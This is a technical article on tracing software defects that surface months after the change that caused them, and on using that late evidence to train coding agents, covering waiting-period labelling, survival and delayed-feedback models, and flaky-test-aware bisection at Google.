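# Assigning credit for software defects that surface long after the change that caused them

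## What a late defect is, and what a training signal needs from it

A late defect is a fault in code that causes its first observed failure long after developers merged the change that introduced it. Until then, tests pass, users get what they asked for, and other people build on the code. Software teams have always had to deal with such defects, but they are a newer problem for anyone who trains *coding agents*, which are language models that read files, edit code and run tests in a loop until they finish a programming task. Training rewards good work and penalises bad work. If a defect appears four months later, someone has to find the piece of work that caused it and identify which part went wrong. They then have to use that finding to correct a model that may since have been retrained or replaced.

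### How a change enters a program

Most teams keep their code in a *repository*, which stores the program and its history. A developer alters the program by recording a *change*, or commit, which is a set of added and deleted lines with an author, a date and a message. The state of the program after a commit is a *snapshot*. Anyone with access can go back to an old snapshot and try to run it, and several methods for tracing defects depend on this.

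A change normally passes several checks before someone merges it into the shared version. The author runs the tests, which are small programs that call the code with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. A colleague reviews the change and may ask for corrections, and a server runs the full set of tests again. An agent's change can take the same route. But tests only cover the inputs that somebody thought of, and a reviewer can't see the code that other people will add later.

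The history also omits some of the work behind a change. Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues point out in *How Bugs Are Born* that developers may rework a commit in response to review comments, and only the reworked version is visible afterwards. The repository normally doesn't contain the steps an agent took to reach its edit, so anyone who wants to train on those steps months later has to store them separately.

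### Faults, failures and the time between them

Programmers use "bug" for both a flaw in the code and the trouble it causes. Late defects need separate terms for the two, because months may pass between them. The usual terms come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, though many errors never do. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

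A fault can lie dormant until the right input activates it. For example, a function that averages a list of numbers divides by the length of the list, so an empty list causes a division by zero. The function works as long as every caller (any other code that uses it) supplies at least one number. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large, complex software become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. They add that failures often result from several coexisting faults.

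The word "adjudged" in their definition matters because calling a particular line the fault is a judgment that needs a standard of correctness, whereas people can observe a failure. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues propose a standard called the perfect test, an imaginary test that can run on any past snapshot, applies the requirements in force at that time, and fails only if the bug is present. The first snapshot to fail this test is the candidate for the *bug-introducing change*, the change that put the fault into the code. Real tests exercise the program along one particular path, so the *first failing change*, the earliest version at which a given test fails, need not be the version that introduced the fault.

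Some bugs have no bug-introducing change. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues describe one in the search engine ElasticSearch, which could download plugins from the code-hosting site GitHub. Around seven months after a developer wrote the relevant lines, GitHub changed its interface and the download stopped working. The fix modified those lines, but they had been correct when the developer wrote them. Penalizing the developer would mean punishing a failure to predict what GitHub would do, and it is hard to see what a programmer, or a model, could learn from that.

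### One defect, four suspects

Consider an invented repository with the following history. "Production" means the running copy of the program that real users depend on.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | An agent merges change A, a function that does not check for empty input |
| 40 | A human merges change B, which can call the function with empty input |
| 120 | A second agent merges change C, a second such caller |
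| 121 | Production fails through C |
| 125 | A fix adds the missing check and deletes no lines |

The failure requires A and either B or C. The check would have made both callers harmless, and its absence would not have mattered if no caller could pass empty input. Removing C alone would have prevented the failure on day 121, but the same failure could still have happened through B, as had been possible for 81 days.

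Four reasonable people could investigate this failure and come back with four different answers:

- The production log points to C, because the failing request came in through C. C is also the newest change, which makes it look guilty.
- Rerunning a test on old snapshots points to B. A test that feeds the program empty input from outside, as a user might, passes until B opens a path to the function and fails from then on.
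- Basic tracing from the fix finds nothing. The method looks up who last touched the lines that the fix deleted or modified, and this fix only added lines.
- Reading the code points to A, because that is where the check is missing.

Most programmers would probably accept the last answer, but it assumes that the function was supposed to handle empty input, which no one can determine from the code alone. If the project had required callers to filter out empty input, A would be correct code and the fault would lie in its callers.

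### How an agent learns from a reward

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard description, in which an agent takes *actions* in an environment and sometimes receives a *reward*, which is a number. The agent's *policy* is its rule of behaviour, which gives each possible action a probability. The sequence of steps on one task is a *trajectory*, and the total reward over a trajectory is its *return*. Many treatments discount later rewards so that they count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

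Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, show what these terms mean for a coding agent. An action is a command that the model writes, such as opening a file, replacing some lines or running a program. After each command the model sees the output, and it chooses the next command on the basis of everything that has happened so far, its *history*. Every step earns a reward of zero until the model submits its work. Then the tests run, and the return is 1 if the submitted code passes and 0 if it does not. (In their actual training runs they also subtracted a penalty from trajectories that went on too long.)

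The model learns through a *policy-gradient* update. In words: let the model attempt a task, see how well the attempt went compared with what one would expect, and then make every action in it a little more likely if it went better, or a little less likely if it went worse. In its simplest form the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\hat{A}(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

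Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to action $a_t$ after history $h_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to shift the weights to make this action more likely, and the small constant $\alpha$ scales the shift. The *advantage* $\hat{A}(\tau)$ measures how much better or worse trajectory $\tau$ did than a baseline, and its sign determines whether the actions become more or less likely. Practical algorithms add safeguards to keep a single update from moving the policy too far.

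For the baseline, Golubev and colleagues let the model attempt each task ten times. They subtract the group's average return from each attempt's return and divide by the group's standard deviation. If four of the ten attempts pass, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.2 and each failing one about −0.8. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If a successful attempt spent its first twenty steps in the wrong file, training makes those steps more likely too. Golubev and colleagues count this among the method's basic weaknesses, because spreading one number over thousands of tokens can make updates noisy and inefficient.

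Suppose that change A had come out of such a training run, and ignore the length penalty. A passes its tests on day 0, so its return is 1, the highest possible, and its advantage cannot be negative. If some of the other nine attempts failed, the update makes everything in A's trajectory more likely, including the omission of the check. If all ten passed, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The missing check cannot count against the agent in either case, because the only evidence against it appears months later.

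### Finding the change and crediting the step

To use that later evidence, a trainer has to solve two problems that different research communities have studied mostly apart from each other.

One is *attribution*, which means finding the change that caused the failure among everything that people and agents merged before day 121. This is a question about the repository, and software engineering researchers have worked on it for decades, usually to predict defects or understand how they arise.

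The other is *credit assignment* within the agent's work on that change. Even when attribution has correctly identified A, the trajectory behind it may contain dozens of steps, and the trouble could have started at any of several. The agent may never have looked at how neighbouring functions treat empty input, or it may have looked and still written the function carelessly. Or the function may have been a reasonable first draft, and the mistake was to test it only on ordinary input. Pignatelli and colleagues quote Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The same is true of failures. Their survey covers how to spread credit over one agent's decisions in time, and explicitly leaves out how to determine which of several agents was responsible.

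Neither solution can replace the other. A method that precisely identifies the decisive step does harm if it is given the wrong trajectory. A trainer who knows that A is at fault but penalises all of its steps equally discourages reading files and running tests as much as it discourages leaving out the check.

The four answers about the invented failure show how much attribution affects training. A trainer who follows the log penalises the second agent for calling a function that had worked for 120 days. That might teach the agent some useful caution about other people's code, but it leaves the policy that wrote A uncorrected. A trainer who follows the rerun test attributes the failure to a human, so there are no weights to update. Basic tracing from the fix identifies no culprit, so A stays in the training data as an example of sound work. Only reading the code leads the trainer to penalise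 the trajectory that left out the check.

Even then, the update needs information that a bug report does not contain: the stored trajectory, with the history at each step, and a numerical score for the defect's severity. It also needs a baseline, because a penalty is meaningful only in comparison with how other changes turned out. Usually it needs the probabilities that the old policy assigned to its actions on day 0 as well. Golubev and colleagues already use a ratio of new to old probabilities to correct for data from the previous training round, and a model may go through many rounds between day 0 and day 125.

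### What agents train on today

Most published training of coding agents instead rewards the agent for passing tests run at the end of the task. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, still describe the pass-or-fail result of the final test run as the most common reward for agents that work on whole repositories. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, likewise describes the typical reward as based on whether the task succeeds.

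The broadest check is *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), which reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. Rewards based on running the code dominate the collection. Some systems that resolve reported issues are exceptions, such as SWE-RL, which replaces test execution with a rule-based similarity score. The review excludes papers that used a plain task-success reward without analysing it, so if anything it understates how common such rewards are. It is harder to know what the large AI companies do internally. The code-editor company Cursor also trains on users' responses in production, though Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated coding environments remain the primary way to train models like theirs.

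### From failure report to policy update

Using evidence from day 121 to replace or supplement the end-of-task test takes several steps, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones.

1. Label the changes. The failure shows that something was defective, but training also needs examples of clean changes, and a change with no known defect may simply not have failed yet.
2. Find the responsible change, either by rerunning a failing test on old snapshots or by working back from the fix.
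3. Divide the responsibility where several changes combined, as A and C did.
4. Choose the signal. A trainer can wait for the late defect itself, put an earlier measurement in its place, or test and replay the code harder so that hidden defects show sooner.
5. Budget the samples: work out how many changes it takes before a delayed and partly mislabelled signal stands out from chance.
6. Pass the credit or blame for the change back to the single steps of the trajectory behind it.
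7. Correct for age, since the feedback concerns an old policy and the update goes to the current one.
8. Check that the agent, once retrained, really does cause fewer late defects.

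## Deciding when a change may be counted as free of defects

A trainer who wants to penalise change A also needs clean changes to compare it with, but no event proves that a change is clean. Anyone assembling a training set on day 100 would have labelled A clean because its defect had not yet surfaced. Some of the changes labelled clean in any such set also have hidden defects, and their number depends on how long defects usually take to surface.

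### How long defects stay hidden

The largest recent count comes from the Linux kernel, where developers who fix a bug can add a "Fixes:" line to the commit message naming the commit that introduced it. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) used these lines from the kernel's history since 2005 to match 125,183 bugs with their fixes and measure the time between them. Bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57% within a year, but 13.5% lasted more than five years. Race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when operations run in a particular order, averaged 5.1 years. Change A was fixed 125 days after it was merged, sooner than the median kernel bug.

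Qu's article did not go through peer review. Its publisher, Pebblebed, is an investment firm, and the article also presents a model Qu built to flag risky commits. So it is worth checking the figures against academic work. Cabral, Minku and colleagues, in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, measured the same kind of delay in ten open-source projects, using an automatic method to trace each fix back to an earlier change. The delays ran from 1 day to 4,210 days, or about 11.5 years. Four of the ten projects show how much the typical delay varies (all figures in days):

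| Project | A quarter found within | Half found within | Three quarters found within | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 2 | 15 | 139.5 | 2,078 |
| Nova | 20 | 97 | 268 | 2,355 |
| Tomcat | 11 | 201 | 871 | 4,210 |
| Spring-integration | 75 | 416.5 | 1,030 | 3,542 |

The kernel's median of 0.7 years, roughly 256 days, is longer than the median in nine of the ten projects, though still within their range. Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories*, found a similar distribution in 16 Java and Python projects, with many same-day fixes followed by a long tail. Among faults that lasted beyond the first day, the most common lifetimes were 256 to 512 days in the Java projects and 128 to 256 days in the Python ones. They dated each fault only from the earliest version in which they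 could reproduce it, so these lifetimes are underestimates. Qu's overall figures therefore look believable, though on the slow side.

There is much less evidence about systems that run on language models. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in one personal-assistant system, which had about 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 unit tests. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and roughly 70% were discovered because a person reading the system's output noticed something odd. In the 60-day case, the operating system was blocking both backups to an external disk and the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that looked normal. Wu counted only failures that someone had found and fully investigated, and the system had been running for about three months when the study closed, so the data could not have included a failure that takes a year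 to notice.

### Are kernel bugs really surfacing faster?

Every study of past bugs has some version of that problem, which can produce false trends. Qu reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 31% for 2014, 54% for 2018 and 69% for 2022. Qu calls this real progress and credits better automated testing, among other things.

The 0% is almost certainly an artefact. Kernel developers made the Fixes: tag standard practice only in October 2013, so the fix for a bug introduced in 2010 and fixed within a year would normally have no tag, and Qu's search would miss it. To have a good chance of entering the data, a 2010 bug had to survive for almost three years. The counts fit this explanation. Qu has 1,033 bugs for 2010 and 11,334 for 2018, and it is hard to believe that kernel developers wrote eleven times as many bugs in 2018. The 2014 figure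 may have the same problem, since developers needed time to adopt the tag. Even across the whole history, Qu estimates that only 28% of fix commits have a proper tag.

Recent changes have the opposite problem. A change is *censored* if any defect it has is still undiscovered when someone reads the data. Qu acknowledges that censoring makes average lifetimes misleading for recent years, because a 2022 bug can't have lasted ten years by January 2026. But Qu treats the share found within a year as a fairer measure, and censoring distorts that too. Of the 11,090 bugs from 2022 found so far, about 7,650 (69%) were found within a year. If another 3,000 bugs from 2022 turn up over the next decade, the share will fall to 54%.

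So the early years lack quick fixes and the recent years lack slow ones, and both gaps make progress look faster than it was. Some of the rise since 2018 may well be real. A fairer test would compare only years after the tag became common and give each the same follow-up period, for instance by counting only bugs found within three years of their introduction.

### The waiting period

Researchers in *just-in-time defect prediction* have had to find a working rule for censored changes. They train models on labelled past changes to estimate, when a developer commits a new change, whether it will turn out to be defective. The true labels arrive late, a delay these researchers call *verification latency*. According to Cabral and colleagues, *Online Defect Prediction for Imbalanced Data* (Tan and colleagues, 2015) found that ignoring this delay makes prediction models look better than they are.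 A model tested that way has learned from labels that nobody would have had at the time.

The usual remedy is a *waiting period*, a fixed time that a change must go without a known defect before it counts as clean. Cabral and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. If a defect comes to light during the waiting period, the change gets the label "defective" at once.
2. If the period ends and nobody has found a defect, the change gets the label "clean".
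3. If a defect comes to light after that, the label switches to "defective" and the model trains on the change a second time.

Tan and colleagues held back even the known defects until the waiting period ended, which wastes information. Sahar, Bangash and colleagues (2022) recount in *IRJIT* that Tabassum and colleagues later followed Cabral's procedure while training on several projects together.

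With a 90-day waiting period, change A counts as a clean example for five weeks, starting on day 90. On day 125, if someone correctly traces the fix to A, its label changes to defective. Changes B and C are still waiting on that day, since B's period runs until day 130 and C's until day 210.

Cabral and colleagues recommend waiting 90 days because the median delay was below or close to that in eight of their ten projects, but they count medians of up to 117 days as close. The median was above 90 days in six of the ten projects, so in those projects more than half of the defects that developers eventually found would first have gone into the training data as clean code.

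### What the waiting period does to the numbers

Suppose that agents and people merge 10,000 changes, of which 200 are defective, and that 30% of the defects come to light during the waiting period. The labels then look like this:

| | Labelled defective | Labelled clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly defective | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Truly clean | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

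The measured defect rate is 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%, when the true rate is 2%. Although 98.6% of the clean labels are correct, 70% of the defective changes are labeled clean, which is a problem for a trainer who cares about late defects. The mislabeling also leaves fewer known defects to learn from, so the trainer needs more changes.

The rate itself is easy to correct if one knows how quickly defects surface. Write $p$ for the true share of defective changes and $F(w)$ for the share of defects that come to light within $w$ days. The measured rate $m$ is the product of the two, so

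$$p = \frac{m}{F(w)} = \frac{0.006}{0.3} = 0.02$$

The value of 0.3 for $F(w)$ is hard to establish. A trainer would normally estimate it from old changes with years of follow-up, by checking what share of their defects had surfaced by the end of the waiting period. The calculated defect rate is sensitive to this estimate. If $F(w)$ were actually 0.2, the same 60 defects would imply a rate of 3%, and if it were 0.4, a rate of 1.5%.

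Using the old figure also assumes that defects in new changes surface at the same pace as defects in old ones, which is doubtful if agents now write code that people used to write. The old changes may also still contain defects that nobody has found, in which case 30% is too high and the corrected rate is too low. The calculation leaves out faults that never cause a failure.

### Waiting longer, or changing the label later

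One way to mislabel fewer defective changes is to wait longer before labelling a change clean. *On the Validity of Retrospective Predictive Performance Evaluation Procedures* (Song, Minku and Yao, 2023) compared waiting periods of 15, 30, 60 and 90 days in 13 projects. Going from 15 to 90 days reduced the proportion of defective changes labelled clean by a median of 14.93%, and by 45.86% in the project where it helped most.

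But waiting longer to label changes can make them less useful as training examples. McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target*, studied 37,524 changes in the Qt and OpenStack projects and found that prediction models perform worse as a project evolves. By the time a change is labeled, the program and the team may be very different. If a coding agent wrote the change, its policy may also have been replaced.

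Requiring near-certainty also means discarding a lot of data. To get reference labels they could trust, Song and colleagues found the time within which 99% of known defects had surfaced and discarded every change younger than that. In the Camel project, this left 9,850 of 30,229 changes.

They also found something encouraging. When they used the imperfect labels to measure the accuracy of prediction models, the result was always within 3% of the true figure, and the choice of waiting period made no significant difference. This is because they read all the labels on one late date. The waiting period only set a minimum age, and most changes had been in the code for much longer. In Song and Minku's *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, where each change got its label as soon as its own period ended, the choice mattered a good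 deal. A trainer who rebuilds a training set should therefore look up every old change again, and not reuse the label it received on day 90. (That average accuracy holds up doesn't mean that a mislabelled change is harmless when an agent trains on it.)

Revising labels during training is more complicated, because changing a label does not undo what the model has already learned from the example. Online advertisers have the same difficulty with customers who click on an advertisement and buy days later. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes two common approaches. One is to wait a long time for the purchase. The other is to train on the click as a failure immediately, then add a duplicate marked as a success if the purchase comes.

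For the 10,000 changes, adding the duplicates almost corrects the overall defect rate. Once all 140 hidden defects have surfaced, the model has trained on 10,140 examples, of which 200, or 1.97%, are labeled defective. But each of the 140 changes appears twice, once labeled clean and once labeled defective. If a certain kind of mistake always surfaces late, the model receives equal numbers of both labels for it and learns that changes containing it are defective half the time.

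### Survival curves

A 90-day waiting period treats a change that is 89 days old as unknown and one that is 91 days old as clean. A *survival curve* avoids this jump by estimating the share of changes that reach each age without a known defect. Young changes contribute data up to their current age.

The standard way to estimate the share of changes that survive to a given age without a known defect is to split time into intervals, work out the share that survives each interval, and multiply these shares. Suppose 1,000 changes are all at least 90 days old, and 6 of them show a defect in their first 90 days. The share surviving is 0.994. Of the other 994, 394 have only just reached day 90. The remaining 600 have another 90 days of history, in which 3 show a defect, so the share surviving this interval is 597 out of 600, or 0.995. The estimated share surviving to day 180 is 0.994 × 0.995, or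 about 98.9%, so about 1.1% of changes show a defect by then. Dividing the 9 known defects by 1,000 would give 0.9%, because it treats the 394 younger changes as if they had already survived the second interval.

This calculation needs the clean changes as well as the defective ones, so Qu's list of fixed bugs is not enough to draw such a curve for kernel commits. The calculation also assumes that newer changes will behave like older ones.

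A survival curve for defects should level off above zero, since most changes have no defect to find, whereas a curve for deaths in medical research eventually reaches zero. But a flat stretch looks much the same whether all the defects have surfaced or the remaining ones are very slow to appear. With delays of up to 11.5 years, a project may not have a long enough history to distinguish the two cases.

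### Estimating the chance that a defect is still to come

Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) fits two models together. One estimates whether a person who saw an advertisement will ever buy, and the other estimates how long the purchase will take if it comes. With defects in place of purchases, $p(x)$ is the probability that a change with features $x$ is defective. The delay before the defect surfaces, in its simplest form, follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$, so a hidden defect has the same chance of surfacing on any given day, however long it has been hidden.

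A change whose defect surfaced after $d$ days contributes $p(x)\,\lambda e^{-\lambda d}$ to the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model. A change with no known defect after $e$ days contributes

$$1 - p(x) + p(x)\,e^{-\lambda e}$$

because it may be clean, or it may be defective and still waiting to fail. Fitting means choosing the values that make all the observations together most probable, an approach that *Display advertising* (2017) calls maximum likelihood estimation of a mixture model. Nobody has to declare a change clean. The fitted model instead gives the probability that an unlabelled change is defective after all:

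$$P(\text{defective} \mid \text{nothing found by day } e) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{-\lambda e}}{1 - p(x) + p(x)\,e^{-\lambda e}}$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.02 and 70% of defects are still hidden at the end of the waiting period. The formula gives a probability of 0.014 / 0.994, or 1.4%, that a change with no reported defects is defective, which matches the 140 wrong labels among 9,940. If the waiting period is 90 days, this probability falls to 1.0% by day 180 and 0.5% by day 360. For a riskier kind of change, with a 20% initial chance of being defective, the probability on day 90 is 15%. A trainer could use these probabilities to give a change with no reported defects slightly less than full credit, with a larger deduction for riskier kinds of change.

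Real defects do not follow the exponential pattern very well, though. Callaghan and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to their fault lifetimes and found that it underestimated the long tail. The kernel figures also suggest a longer tail, since an exponential distribution with a median of 0.7 years has a mean of about 1.0 years, less than half of the 2.1 years that Qu reports. A model that underestimates the tail will overestimate the chance that old code is free of defects. A more flexible delay curve would help, but fitting its tail requires changes with a long history, because in data from recent changes alone, a 2% defect rate with 30% of the defects found so far looks the same as a 0.6% rate with all of them found.

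*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses probabilities of this kind to evaluate a model while labels are still pending. Each pending case counts partly as positive and partly as negative, so the 9,940 changes would count as 140 defects and 9,800 clean changes. In the paper's experiments, this recovered recall (the share of actual positives that a model catches) in some real settings but only partly corrected several other measures. The bias of the estimate depends on how far off the probabilities are.

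In training, assuming the same delay for every agent would cause the worst errors. Suppose 2% of the changes written by each of two agents are defective. Users use the first agent's code immediately, so 60% of its defects surface during the waiting period, compared with 30% of the second agent's. Their measured defect rates are therefore 1.2% and 0.6%. A trainer who applies one delay curve to both will conclude that the second agent writes half as many defective changes, and will reward it for defects that are harder to notice.

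Chapelle's approach can allow for this if the delay model includes features of the change, such as how often the code runs. A change's age in days is a poor measure of how much its code has been used. No caller could pass empty input to A's function until change B arrived on day 40, so the first 40 of A's 90 days without a reported defect were no evidence about the missing check. The other 50 were evidence only to the extent that someone sent empty input through B.

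## Finding the responsible change by rerunning a failing test

Someone with a test that fails because of a defect can look for the responsible change by running the test on old snapshots of the code until they find where it stopped passing. Unlike tracing from the fix, this can begin before anyone has fixed the defect.

### Binary search through the history

The standard procedure is *bisection*. It needs one version that passes the test and a later version that fails it.

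1. Run the test on the version halfway between them.
2. If it fails, the test broke at that version or earlier, so that version becomes the new failing end of the range. If it passes, the break came later, and that version becomes the new passing end.
3. Repeat until the two ends are neighbours. The failing one is the first failing change.

Every run halves the number of candidates, so 1,024 changes take 10 runs and 2,048 take 11. A long history alone is not much of a problem. *SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 1975 programming book, and the version-control program Git has had a command for it since 2005.

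In the invented repository, the test that feeds the program empty input from outside passes on day 0, just after A is merged, and fails on day 121. If changes arrive at a steady rate, the search first tests the version from about day 60, which fails. The version from day 30 passes, the one from day 45 fails, and a few more runs narrow the range to change B on day 40. The search cannot identify A because it starts from a version that already contains it.

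Bisection works only if the failure is reproducible, the old versions still build, and the test keeps failing after it first fails. Suppose a bug appeared on day 10, someone accidentally removed it on day 20, and it came back on day 60. The search could end at day 10 or day 60, depending on which versions it tests.

### What a flaky test does to the search

A *flaky test* can pass and fail on the same code. The cause may be a race condition in the program, a badly written test or an unreliable machine. Suppose a test fails falsely 10% of the time, and about five of the ten runs in a search are on good versions. The chance that none of those five runs fails falsely is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%.

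In the other 41% of searches, the result is wrong but looks normal. After a false failure on a good version, the search only considers earlier versions, which are all good too. If the remaining runs pass, as they probably will, the search ends at the version that falsely failed and wrongly identifies its change as the cause.

The obvious remedy is to run the test twice on each version and count a failure only if both runs fail. If the runs are independent, this cuts the chance of a false failure to 1% per version and raises the chance of avoiding one altogether to about 95%. It also doubles the number of runs to 20. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023) report in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* that at Google the accuracy of this approach levels off as reruns increase, while the computation required keeps rising in proportion.

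### Flake Aware Culprit Finding

Their paper describes a search that accounts for flakiness from the start. Google doesn't have the machines to run every test on every change, so when a test fails, any of the changes since its last pass may be responsible. The method assigns a probability to each of these changes being the culprit, and another to there being no culprit because the original failure was just flakiness.

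Write $P(C_i)$ for the probability that suspect $i$ is the culprit, counting from the oldest, with "no culprit" in the last place. Let $f$ be the test's estimated rate of false failures. The method assumes that a test may fail on good code but never passes on broken code. After a pass at version $k$, the probabilities therefore change as follows:

$$P(C_i \mid \text{pass at } k) \propto \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \le k \\ (1-f)\,P(C_i) & \text{if } i > k \end{cases}$$

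A pass clears every suspect up to and including $k$, because version $k$ contains all of them. A failure is weaker evidence:

$$P(C_i \mid \text{fail at } k) \propto \begin{cases} P(C_i) & \text{if } i \le k \\ f\,P(C_i) & \text{if } i > k \end{cases}$$

If the culprit came after $k$, or there is no culprit, the failure must have been false, so the probability of each of those possibilities shrinks by the factor $f$. In both cases, one then divides the probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1.

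The method adds up the suspects' probabilities, starting with the oldest, and picks the version where the sum reaches 50% as the next one to test. If the version just before it has not been run and is still worth testing, the method tests that one first, because it may be the last version that passes before the culprit.

Suppose there are four suspect changes and the false-failure rate is 10%. With no other information, each suspect and "no culprit" start at a probability of 20%. The running sum reaches 60% at change 3, so the first run is at change 2, one version earlier.

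| | Start | If change 2 passes | If change 2 fails | If change 2 fails, then change 1 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | 20% | 0% | 43.5% | 0% |
| Change 2 | 20% | 0% | 43.5% | 76.9% |
| Change 3 | 20% | 33.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| Change 4 | 20% | 33.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| No culprit | 20% | 33.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |

If the run fails, changes 1 and 2 keep their 0.2 and the other three possibilities drop to 0.02 each. The total is 0.46, so changes 1 and 2 each have a probability of 0.2 divided by 0.46, or 43.5%. The method next runs the test at change 1. If it passes, bisection would stop and return change 2, but the probability that change 2 is responsible is only 76.9%. The method reruns the test at change 2, and each new failure makes the alternatives ten times less likely relative to it. Reaching Google's threshold of 99.99% takes four more failures. A single pass during those reruns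 would clear change 2.

The starting probabilities can differ between changes. Google first uses the build system's record of which files depend on which to remove changes that can't affect the test. Changes to files closer to the test in the dependency graph get a higher starting probability. The probability of "no culprit" is based on how often past failures turned out to be flaky. For a very flaky test, the first run is usually a repeat at the newest version, because one pass there rules out every suspected change and ends the search.

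### Accuracy and cost at Google

Henderson, Dorward and colleagues compared the new method with bisection on 13,600 test breakages. The variants of bisection ran the test one, two, four, six or eight times per version. About 60% of the breakages had a real culprit, and the rest were flaky failures. Every variant of the new method was more accurate overall than every variant of bisection.

When there was a real culprit, bisection with one run per version found it about 96.1% of the time. The full version of Google's method found it about 97.5% of the time, making roughly a third fewer errors. The gap was much wider for flaky failures, where the right answer is that no change is to blame.

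Bisection with one run per version took the least computation overall. The full method came second, ahead of bisection with two runs, though more of its searches took an extreme amount of computation. The better starting probabilities reduced the computation needed but did not by themselves make the search more accurate.

The reference answers came from Google's production system, which uses the new method. A separate program checked them by rerunning each test at least eight times at the relevant versions and again hours later. Even with this demanding check, taking the cases from one method's output may still favour that method in the comparison.

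### Accurate for tests, less accurate for changes

A year later, the Google team reported two measures of the culprit finder's accuracy in *SafeRevert* (Henderson and colleagues), a paper on automatically undoing, or *reverting*, breaking changes. The culprit finder was right for 99.54% of failing tests, but only 77.37% of the changes it blamed were real culprits.

Both figures can be true because a bad change often breaks many tests. Suppose that 10 bad changes break 99 tests each, and the search gets all 990 right. For each of another 10 failing tests, it blames a different change that broke nothing. The search is right for 990 of 1,000 tests, but only 10 of the 20 changes it blames are bad. At Google, reverting every change the culprit finder blamed would have meant 300 to 500 reverts a day, about 20 to 130 of them wrong.

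Google's existing rule was to revert a change only if at least ten failing tests were traced to it. SafeRevert instead trains a model to predict whether a suspected change is a real culprit, using features such as the number of failing tests traced to it, those tests' history of flakiness and the size of the change. On two weeks of held-out data, it would have reverted 55.7% of the real culprits, compared with 26.3% under the old rule. The share of wrong reverts fell from 1.5% to 0.5%. The production system was still under construction when the paper appeared, so these results come from replaying past data.

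For training, the accuracy per change matters more, because the trainer will penalise the trajectory behind each blamed change. A late defect also tends to come with very little evidence, perhaps one failing test that was written last week and has no history to show whether it is flaky. A single test would never trigger Google's ten-test rule. The trainer can at least rerun the new test many times on the versions on either side of the suspected change before penalising the trajectory.

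Repairing the flaky tests can also reduce these mistakes. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do this at Uber. The model repaired 47.6% of the flaky tests with reproducible failures, and developers accepted 51.8% of those repairs, so about a quarter of these tests received an accepted fix.

### Narrowing the list of suspects first

Each run can be slow. At the software company SAP, building, installing and testing one version of its HANA database can take several hours. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (An, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes Fonte, a tool that aims to reduce the number of runs by examining the current failing version before the search begins.

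Fonte records which code the failing test executes and discards every change that never touched that code, along with changes that only altered formatting or comments. On 206 bugs in Java projects, this left about 11% of the candidate changes and never discarded the responsible one. Fonte then scores the remaining changes by giving code that runs mainly in failing tests a high suspicion score, which raises the scores of the changes that wrote or edited that code. The responsible change ranked first for 32% of the bugs and in the top five for about 69%.

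Bisection can use these scores by splitting the total suspicion in half at each step instead of the number of changes. This saved an average of 6.3 runs per bug compared with ordinary bisection over the full history. Roughly half of the saving comes from the filtering, since cutting the list to 11% saves about three halvings. When both searches started from the shortened list, using the scores saved runs for 65% of the bugs and required more runs for 8%. An and colleagues also tried Fonte on 23 failures at SAP and expected it to save 32% of the runs.

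Fonte gives older changes lower scores because a bug in old code would probably have been found already. Late defects are exceptions, so this penalty could lower the score of the change that caused them. Fonte measures age by the number of later relevant changes to the same code, not in days. If nobody edited A's function between day 0 and day 121, A would lose nothing. In heavily edited code the penalty is considerable. At the best setting, a change followed by ten relevant edits keeps only 35% of its score for that code.

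### Why late defects are the hard case

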